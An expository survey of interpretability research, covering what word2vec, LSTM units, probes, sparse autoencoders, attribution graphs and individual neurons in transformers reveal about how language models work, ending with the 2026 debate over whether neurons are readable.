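Studies of language change show advantages for both shallow embeddings and neural language models. In *From sunblock to softblock*, Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026) used word2vec and averaged RoBERTa vectors to investigate where new words arise. In published writing, both kinds of vectors suggested that new words fill gaps between existing ones and appear in topics of growing popularity, though RoBERTa's evidence for the second pattern was weaker. On Twitter, only word2vec supported the link with growing topics. RoBERTa splits unusual spellings into pieces and tends to place words that share pieces close together. It placed *smol*, an affectionate spelling of *small*, near *smthin* and *smoooooth* rather than near words like *cute*.

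Contextual vectors have the advantage when a few sentences contribute more than the rest to a measured change in a word's meaning. *Dynamics of Meaning* (Jayatilleke and de Silva, 2026) studied changes in Sinhala, the largest language of Sri Lanka, between the 13th and 20th centuries. Jayatilleke and de Silva computed contextual vectors with a version of Llama, then left out one sentence at a time to see how much the measured change depended on it. A small set of sentences accounted for a significant part of the change. An average vector for each century would show that the word's meaning had changed, but not how much of the change came from those few sentences.

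It is also uncertain whether static vectors are safer for small collections. *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales* (2024) cites Ehrmanntraut and colleagues for the claim that static vectors perform better on such collections. But Jayatilleke and de Silva describe a 2023 experiment on detecting changes of meaning in texts of about 150,000 words. Performance fell by an average of 67% across two static methods and a version of BERT, and BERT was the most stable of the three.

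### Questions about words and questions about sentences

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near which others, so a researcher can judge whether it suits a question by asking whether someone could answer that question from a list of such pairs. The list is enough to show which topics a newspaper associates with *obese*, or whether a word's main use has changed. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) notes that static embeddings make shifts in a word's predominant use fairly easy to measure, but have difficulty with words that have many senses.

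The list isn't enough to establish what the newspaper claims. "Obese people are lazy" and "obese people are not lazy" both put *obese* near *lazy*. A newspaper that often argued against the stereotype, or quoted insults in order to condemn them, could therefore bring the two words closer together in the model. Someone who took the similarity as evidence that this newspaper considers obese people lazy would be wrong, even if the measurement were perfectly stable and the arithmetic fully explained.

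Word2vec also doesn't record who did what to whom. If a newspaper reports on police attacking protesters and on protesters attacking police, the vectors can link "police", "protesters" and "attack", but they can't show which side the newspaper more often presents as the attacker. Choosing a shallow model for such a question doesn't make the answer more transparent, because the model lacks the information needed to answer it.

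A deep model does receive that information, but its vectors may not reflect it clearly. Mahajan and colleagues added a negation before a word in a sentence and measured how far the word's contextual vector turned. They expected a large change and didn't find one in any model they tested. A classifier could still detect the negation from a small turn, but a researcher who only compares vectors by cosine could miss it in a deep model too. For the question about *obese* and *lazy*, reading a sample of the sentences that contain both words would be safer.

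## What has been read out of recurrent networks

A recurrent network receives the word order and context that word2vec discards. According to the black-box objection, nobody can find out what the network does with them. When word2vec appeared in 2013, few people had tried to find out for networks trained on real text. Over the next six years, researchers examined several recurrent networks, most of them LSTMs, and worked out what some of their parts do.

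### How an LSTM keeps information

A plain recurrent network recomputes its whole state at every word and passes it through tanh each time, so information from early words tends to fade. The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state c, which can stay almost unchanged from one word to the next. At each word, the network computes

f_t = σ(W_f h_(t-1) + U_f x_t + b_f)

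i_t = σ(W_i h_(t-1) + U_i x_t + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o h_(t-1) + U_o x_t + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_g h_(t-1) + U_g x_t + b_g)

c_t = f_t × c_(t-1) + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The first three lines define the forget gate, the input gate and the output gate. Each gate has one number between 0 and 1 for every position in the cell state, and the multiplications in the last two lines go position by position. The vector g holds candidate values. A position in the cell state keeps its old value where the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, and takes the candidate value where the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1. The output gate sets how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network. A unit is one position in the cell state together with its gates.

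Suppose one unit stores 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the network is processing "the keys to the cabinet". At *keys* the unit stores 1. For the next three words, its forget gate is 0.98 and its input gate is 0.02, and the candidate is 0 for *to* and *the* and −1 for *cabinet*. After *cabinet* the cell state is 0.92, so the unit still indicates a plural subject. If both gates had been 0.5 for those three words, the cell state would be −0.375, which would indicate a singular subject and favor *is* as the next word.

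With 300 units, the recurrent part of an LSTM has 721,200 parameters, four times as many as the 180,300 in the plain network described earlier. But researchers have something to look for in an LSTM, because the values of its gates show when a unit stores information and when it discards it.

### Units that people can read

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They then colored each character of a text by the value of a single unit. One unit's value was high at the start of each line and fell with every character, which would help the network predict the line break after about 70 characters. Another unit was on only inside quotation marks. In the source code, some units switched on inside comments, and the value of one rose with the indentation.

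The quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training had only traced errors back through 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with a model that counts sequences and uses only the last 20 characters. The best recurrent network predicted both texts better, and its file was at most 11 megabytes, compared with 3 gigabytes for the counting model. In the source code, the LSTM was much better at predicting a closing brace whose opening brace was more than 20 characters back, though its advantage shrank beyond about 60.

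These units are hand-picked examples. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, point out that most of the units in that study were uninterpretable and that it isn't clear how the readable ones contribute to a prediction. Karpathy and colleagues watched the quotation unit but didn't switch it off to see whether the network failed to close quotations without it. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) adds that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from inspecting single units, and that the method gets less useful as networks grow.

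Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit whose role they could also test by changing its value. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, again only to predict the next character. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units to label reviews as positive or negative, with a penalty that favored using few units. The classifier relied almost entirely on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%.

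Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit's value and had the network generate reviews. With the unit at 1, the network produced positive reviews ("Best hammock ever!"). With the unit at −1, it produced negative ones, though these sometimes included a positive sentence. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the unit affects the network's output.

The unit worked less well outside product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, where hospitality and atmosphere matter more, the network's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With all the examples it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of an older and simpler method, a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common phrases of up to five words.

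### Which noun the verb agrees with

A text's sentiment depends mostly on which words it contains, so recognizing sentiment doesn't show that a recurrent network uses sentence structure. Subject-verb agreement is a better test. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun nearest to the verb, *cabinet*, is singular, but the subject, *keys*, is plural, so a program has to find the subject to get the verb right. Linguists call a noun like *cabinet* an attractor.

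Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained a small LSTM with 50 units on about 121,500 sentences from Wikipedia. It read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but most sentences are easy, and a network that received only the common nouns, in order, was wrong just 4.2% of the time. The difference was larger in sentences with four attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. On these, the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time, while networks that received only nouns were wrong up to 84% of the time.

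That network was trained only on this task. Linzen and colleagues also tested language models, which are trained only to predict the next word, by checking whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Their own small model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google model with about a billion weights was wrong 28.5% of the time after a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words isn't enough for a network to learn agreement.

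This conclusion lasted about two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained language models with 650 units in each layer and tuned them more carefully. On Linzen and colleagues' test, their English model came close to the network trained specifically on agreement. But a network might predict *bark* after "dogs in the neighbourhood" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To rule out this use of meaning, they replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words with random words of the same grammatical form, as in "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passed if it assigned a higher probability to *finds* than to *find*.

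| Language | Ordinary sentences | Nonsense sentences | Nonsense sentences, LSTM limited to five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 78.0% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 58.2% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 85.7% |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the ordinary sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only two or three points above the network. The English figures are less certain because they come from only 41 ordinary sentences and their nonsense versions. Gulordava and colleagues couldn't say which of the differences between their models and the earlier ones mattered most.

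### From behavior to mechanism

The makers of a recurrent network can't tell by looking at its weights which ones lead it to prefer *are* after a plural subject. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues answered much of this question by experimenting on Gulordava and colleagues' English model, which has two layers of 650 units.

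They first tested the model's behavior on sentences with a fixed structure, such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", which they generated from short lists of words. There were 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The model almost never made a mistake when the verb directly followed the subject. With a singular subject and a plural attractor ("the boy near the cars"), it was right 87.2% of the time.

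Next they looked for the units responsible by ablation, setting each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeating the tests. Units 776 and 988 stood out.

| Sentence type | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb directly after the subject | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
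| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%, and guessing would score 50%. Without unit 988, the model scored close to chance after singular subjects but still handled plural ones, and without unit 776 the pattern reversed. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 988 the singular unit and 776 the plural unit. Tests on sentences from Wikipedia had revealed only the plural unit, because those sentences mix easy and hard cases.

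They then recorded the gates of both units word by word. At a singular subject, the singular unit's input gate opened and its forget gate closed, which cleared the old value. The forget gate then stayed near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, as in the example with *keys* and *cabinet*. The output gate opened just before the verb. The weights from each unit to the output also differ in sign between singular and plural verbs, so the stored value makes one form more probable and the other less. The gates followed the expected pattern, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

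This still doesn't explain what signals to the gates that the verb hasn't come yet. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units track sentence structure. They fitted a regression that used the activity of all the units to predict how many phrases were still unfinished at each word. It accounted for 85% of the variation and relied heavily on a small group of units. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, rose from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply right after it, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between.

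Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates are strongly positive, and its weights to their input gates are strongly negative. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, the effect reverses and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

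The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the other two. The unit didn't stand out when Lakretz and colleagues switched off single units. On most of the sentences with attractors, switching off all the syntax units together did more damage than switching off random groups of the same size, but that doesn't isolate 1150's contribution. They also found no readable pattern in the other syntax units. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), still describes 1150 as following the link between the main subject and its verb across different constructions.

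The network also has a cruder method. Ten other units record the grammatical number of the most recent noun, which is enough for easy sentences, and switching them off reduced accuracy on those sentences. When the network chose the wrong verb, the singular and plural units almost always still held the right number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the cruder units had outweighed them. They left this for later research, but it is a specific, testable explanation of a mistake, the kind that critics of black boxes ask for.

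### Replacing a network with a diagram

Lakretz and colleagues explained how a network handles one grammatical rule, but that network does much more. For some very simple tasks, researchers can describe a whole network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) turned trained networks into finite automata. A finite automaton is a diagram with a limited number of states and an arrow from each state for every possible symbol. An automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, for example, needs only two states, and each 1 switches it from one state to the other.

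To build the diagram, their program first tests whether the network accepts various short strings, and draws the smallest automaton that fits the results. Then it looks for a string that the automaton and the network classify differently. To find one, it groups the network's hidden states into a few regions, treats each region as a state in a second, rough automaton, and compares the two automata. When they differ on a string, the program runs that string through the network to find out which is wrong. It corrects the first automaton or divides a region accordingly, and continues until the two automata match or time runs out.

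On seven small benchmark languages, the program recovered the correct rules in under two seconds each. It also exposed networks that had learned the wrong rule. Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognize balanced parentheses, and it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the program found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, had a perfect score on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, yet it accepted *25.net*, which has no @ sign. Testing 1,000 random strings of each length didn't reveal these mistakes.

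The method works badly for networks with complicated behavior. For the email network it produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training examples. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words would be far harder, since every state would need an arrow for each word.

### Explaining a single answer

Someone who classifies texts may only want to know why a network gave a certain answer. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erase a word and measure how the probability p of the correct answer changes. If L is −log p with the word and L′ is −log p without it, the word's importance is

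(L′ − L) / L

If erasing a word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the word's importance is about 5.6. In film reviews, *masterpiece* had an average importance of 32 in an LSTM but only 3.3 in a plain recurrent network, which was also less accurate.

Some words have negative importance, meaning that the network does better without them. One example is *skip* in the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Such words point to sources of error, including irony and words like *shame* that describe the plot rather than the film.

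Li and colleagues also erased single positions in the word vectors fed into a network. With GloVe, one position mattered far more than the rest on nearly every task, and its size was related to how common a word is. But when they removed it and another such position and retrained the network, accuracy didn't fall. Erasure shows what a particular trained network relies on, but the same information may be available elsewhere.

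Word erasure can be misleading when a word is negated. In the earlier example of a classifier with a hidden unit, erasing *good* from "not good" raised the score, which makes *good* look like a negative word.

Contextual decomposition, a method from Murdoch and colleagues, divides the network's state into what comes from a chosen phrase alone and everything that involves the rest of the sentence. It gives *good* a score of 1.1, *not* a score of −0.2, and *not good* a score of −1.1. The phrase scores 2 lower than the sum of its words, which is the effect of the negation.

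In an LSTM, the phrase and its context combine where the input gate multiplies the candidate. If the gate and the candidate are each written as a part from the phrase plus a part from the context, their product expands into separate terms, and the method assigns every mixed term to the context. But the gates and the candidate pass through σ and tanh, and applying either function to a sum doesn't give a separate value for each part. The method therefore adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output. If two parts are both 1, tanh of their total is 0.964. The part added first contributes 0.762 and the second contributes 0.202, so each part's average is 0.482.

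Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with erasure and three other methods on the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. The other four methods rated *favorite* as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which is how a person would explain the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues also used it to find cases where the LSTM had learned that a negation reverses a phrase's sentiment.

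A plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the network, though. Murdoch and colleagues compared their scores for single words with the weights of a logistic regression and found a correlation of 0.76 on film reviews. This is evidence of faithfulness only if the LSTM treats single words much as the regression does. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, notes that the method "is only an approximation" and can't calculate the exact effect of a word. A classifier that adds up word scores does give exact effects, but in Murdoch and colleagues' study it was less accurate, classifying 83.2% of film reviews correctly compared with the LSTM's 87.2%.

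### What a probe can show

Lakretz and colleagues' regression is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal states. Many earlier studies relied on probes alone. The objection to this is that a high score may reflect what the probe learned in training instead of what the network represents.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own memorization. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, which consists of LSTMs that read a text in both directions. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are random, ELMo can't have learned them, so the probe has to memorize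 them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer does almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of probe can also affect which part of a network appears to encode more grammar. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between its accuracy on real and meaningless labels was larger on the second.

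*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. The task always gives *love* the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The best strategy is therefore to memorize each word's label, which makes the task a poor imitation of a linguistic one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check on probes.

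Even a selective probe can't establish that the network uses the information the probe finds. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists this among the questions that later research on probes took up. This limitation is why ablation matters so much in Lakretz and colleagues' study. They used a probe to find the syntax units, then switched those units off to see whether the network got worse at agreement.

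### Information without a direction of its own

Probes and ablations can also miss things. Linear probing relies on each piece of information having its own direction in the hidden state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks where this is false. They trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, simpler relatives of the LSTM, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them.

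The smallest networks stored a sequence of symbols much as the number 372 combines three digits at different scales. The network represents each symbol as a vector that has the same direction wherever the symbol occurs but is smaller for each later position, and it adds all the vectors together. To repeat the sequence, it outputs the symbol with the largest vector, receives that symbol back as input, subtracts it and goes on to the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations", because each layer has to come off before the next is readable. Attempts to read the whole sequence at once with a probe failed, including one that used a probe with a hidden layer.

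They tested their explanation by replacing stored symbols in the hidden state and counting how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly.

| Assumption behind the edit | 64 units | 128 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own directions | 0% | 1% | 91% |
| Each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own directions | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| Positions differ in scale | 87% | 89% | 95% |

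The networks with 512 units have separate directions for each position, so a standard probe would work on them. But edits based on scale also succeed on these networks, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the network uses the mechanism the edit is based on. Csordás and colleagues think the scale edits succeed in large networks because the gates in these networks also close in order as the sequence goes on, and the edits can imitate this.

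This was a toy task, and only small networks depended on scale alone. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs, and perhaps transformers and newer recurrent designs such as Mamba, can do the same, but they didn't test any of these. Their result matters mostly as a warning about negative findings. If a linear probe can't recover who attacked whom from a hidden state, the information may still be there.

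### A general theory and a set of case studies

Levy and Goldberg's formula gives the target for every pair of words in any word2vec model, whatever text it learned from. Nothing comparable exists for the units of an LSTM. Lakretz and colleagues repeated their key findings with networks trained from different random starting weights, but units 776 and 988 are specific to one network, and anyone who studies another has to search again for the units that track grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues' explanation also covers only a few of the network's 1,300 units and one rule of English grammar.

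The findings about recurrent networks, however, describe how a model finds the subject of a sentence, carries its grammatical number past other nouns and uses it at the verb, even in new nonsense sentences. Word2vec has no such procedure to explain. Its vectors can record that *keys* is plural and *cabinet* singular, but the model has nowhere to store which of them is the subject of a sentence.

A sociologist who wants to know whom a newspaper presents as the attacker needs a model that can do something similar with roles. The studies of agreement offer a way to check a candidate measure, though not the measure itself, because the number units record only whether a subject is singular or plural. The sociologist could train a probe to identify the attacker, compare it with a control task, test it on sentences with the roles reversed, and switch off the units it relies on. That would take far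 more work than computing a cosine similarity.

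## How far present-day language models can be read

Transformers have replaced the recurrent networks that Lakretz and colleagues studied, so whether anyone can look inside a deep model is now mainly a question about transformers. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) notes that people who call these models black boxes may be claiming that nobody can look inside them or that nobody has finished understanding what is there. Henry wrote this after a university talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany called AIs black boxes because no one fully understands how they work, a reason that supports only the second claim.

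### The parts of a transformer

A transformer starts with a static vector for each word or piece of a word and changes it layer by layer. Each layer adds two vectors to a running total r:

r_new = r_old + a + m

The vector a comes from attention, which brings in information from other words in the text. The vector m comes from a small network that has one hidden layer and processes each word position separately. Researchers call the units in these hidden layers neurons and the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next word.

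Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the total, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta lets anyone download, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Anyone with the model can print the activation of every neuron at every word.

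For several years, most researchers thought reading neurons one by one was hopeless. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two early measurements of language models, both from 2023, that were also discouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a small model, gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 points for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

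### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts overlap in this way, a second network might be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the model and computes a longer list of numbers f, one for each of its features:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each feature's number by a fixed direction and adding the results. Training brings the rebuilt vector close to the original and penalizes large values in f, so that only a few features are active at a time. SPINE did much the same with word2vec's vectors, but here x is a contextual vector, so two occurrences of the same word can have different features.

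A toy example shows how a vector of two numbers can hold three concepts. Suppose the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with no biases. For x = (2, 0), the dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and twice the first direction gives back (2, 0) exactly. But if the first two concepts are both present with a strength of 2, x is (1, 1.73) and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The rebuilt vector is (0.5, 0.87), only half as long as the original. The method works best when few concepts occur together.

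*Towards Monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. Sparse autoencoders now exist for many open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, lists some for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

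The rebuilt vectors leave out information the model uses. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when the best autoencoders of the time are inserted, so that later layers receive the rebuilt vectors instead of the originals. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a calculation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which can make the predictions even worse. Someone who reads only the features may therefore miss much of what makes the model predict well.

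*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two practical tasks. The first was steering, which means changing a model's internal state so that its output moves towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and the autoencoders did badly. The second task was detecting whether a text contains a concept. One of the best methods for this was to average the model's internal vectors over texts with the concept and subtract the average over texts without it. This is almost the same calculation as building a semantic direction from words like *rich* and *poor*.

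The simple detection method had the advantage of labelled examples, which an autoencoder does not use to find its features. But a researcher who already knows what to measure can usually supply examples, and then the autoencoder may add little. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast about AI, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

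### Tracing an answer through its steps

A list of active features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to explain this. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict what the model's hidden layers will add to the running total, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds its own input. For each prompt, the researchers added the difference between this prediction and the true value as an error term, so that the final answer stayed the same. They also fixed the attention weights at their values for that prompt. With these parts fixed, the total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier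 features, the words of the prompt and the errors. The graph has an arrow for each contribution, and the researchers delete the arrows that matter least.

In one example, Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with *Austin*. In the graph, *Dallas* activated features for Texas, and *capital* activated features for naming a capital city. Arrows from both groups led to a feature for saying *Austin*. Another arrow ran directly from *Dallas* to *Austin*, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

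To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues switched off the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt. Haiku then answered *Sacramento*, California's capital. This shows that the Texas features had contributed to the original answer.

This restores a set of contributions that add up exactly, which researchers lose when they move from adding up word scores to using a deep network. But the sum holds only for one prompt, and some of its terms are errors that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model connected those particular words.

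Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from the prompts where the method worked, so they make Haiku look more readable than a random sample of its answers would. Anthropic said at the time that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words.

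### Circuits made of neurons

Some of this work may not need a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced subject-verb agreement through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. (This is Aryaman Arora of *AxBench*, not the Arora of the theories about word vectors.)

Their test sentences came in pairs, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". They measured how much higher the model scored *have* than *has* as the next word, then estimated each neuron's importance with the formula

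importance = (activation in one sentence − activation in the other) × slope

where the slope is how quickly the difference between *have* and *has* changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron has an activation of 2 with the plural subject and 0.5 with the singular one, and the slope is 0.4, its importance is 0.6. To calculate the slopes, they held attention and other non-linear parts fixed, much as an attribution graph does.

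They then kept the most important neurons, which they call the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. Let m be the difference between the two verb scores. They define the circuit's faithfulness as

[m(circuit only) − m(no neurons)] / [m(whole model) − m(no neurons)]

where "no neurons" means that all neurons are at their averages. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with no neurons and 4.8 with the circuit only. The faithfulness is then 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit to its averages and putting that result in place of "circuit only" in the formula. A good circuit scores close to 1 on the first test and close to 0 on the second, which means that the remaining neurons can't do the job without it.

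About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's total, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. However, the sentences followed four simple patterns. Attention also kept working normally throughout, so the neurons are only part of the mechanism. Lakretz and colleagues had also tested how individual units in the LSTM store whether the subject is singular or plural, which a list of important neurons doesn't show.

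Earlier researchers had found neurons much less useful partly because they studied the vector that a hidden layer adds to the total instead of the activations of its neurons. This made the circuits about 100 times as large. Like the units of a recurrent network, the activations come right after a non-linear function is applied to each one separately, so their axes are less arbitrary than those of the vector.

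Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment with cities, states and capitals on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for the step from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer. The intermediate step therefore isn't unique to Haiku or created by Anthropic's transcoder.

### Whether neurons are already readable

The debate about neurons became public on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, and had earlier helped convince the field that individual neurons mix unrelated jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole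 is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can have two.

Cammarata counts a neuron that responds to several things as readable if a person can see why those things share a neuron. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain *iy*. Another responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Under the superposition theory, by contrast, a neuron's concepts may have nothing in common. The figure of 90% also depends on how weak a response has to be before researchers ignore it, and Cammarata warns against taking it too literally.

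Other researchers get different results because they count differently. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to describe the texts that strongly activate a neuron, break each description into separate conditions and group similar ones. In three open models, it found between about 2 and 5.5 meanings per neuron on average. The method deliberately starts by keeping every plausible cue, so it could count *diy* and "do it yourself" separately, while Cammarata would count them as one. The models were also smaller than Cammarata's.

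Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the running total as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word *John* more likely, because the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But anyone who reads "adds *John*" still has to find out which John it refers to.

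Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Its accuracy was 95%, but the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. The researchers also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces, which is better evidence that the descriptions are right. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

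| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | How many neuron poles have one main job, including related offshoots | Roughly 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | How many meanings the texts that strongly activate a neuron have | About 2 to 5.5 on average |
| Shone and Dunlap | How often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of sampled cases or less |
| Tigges and colleagues | How well a description predicts whether a neuron is active | 95% accuracy against random text |

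These results are compatible, because a neuron can respond to several kinds of text, add the same word in all of them, and have a description that predicts most of its strong activations. Together, the results are good evidence that neurons are not mostly arbitrary mixtures, at least in open models of this kind.

Nanda, less impressed than many readers, called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture of interpretability, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) says he objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. His standard is clearer from an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, in which he called neural networks "only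 kind of a black box" because researchers know exactly what happens mathematically but not what it means. By that standard, a model is readable when people know what its calculations mean, and a short description of each neuron would only be a start.

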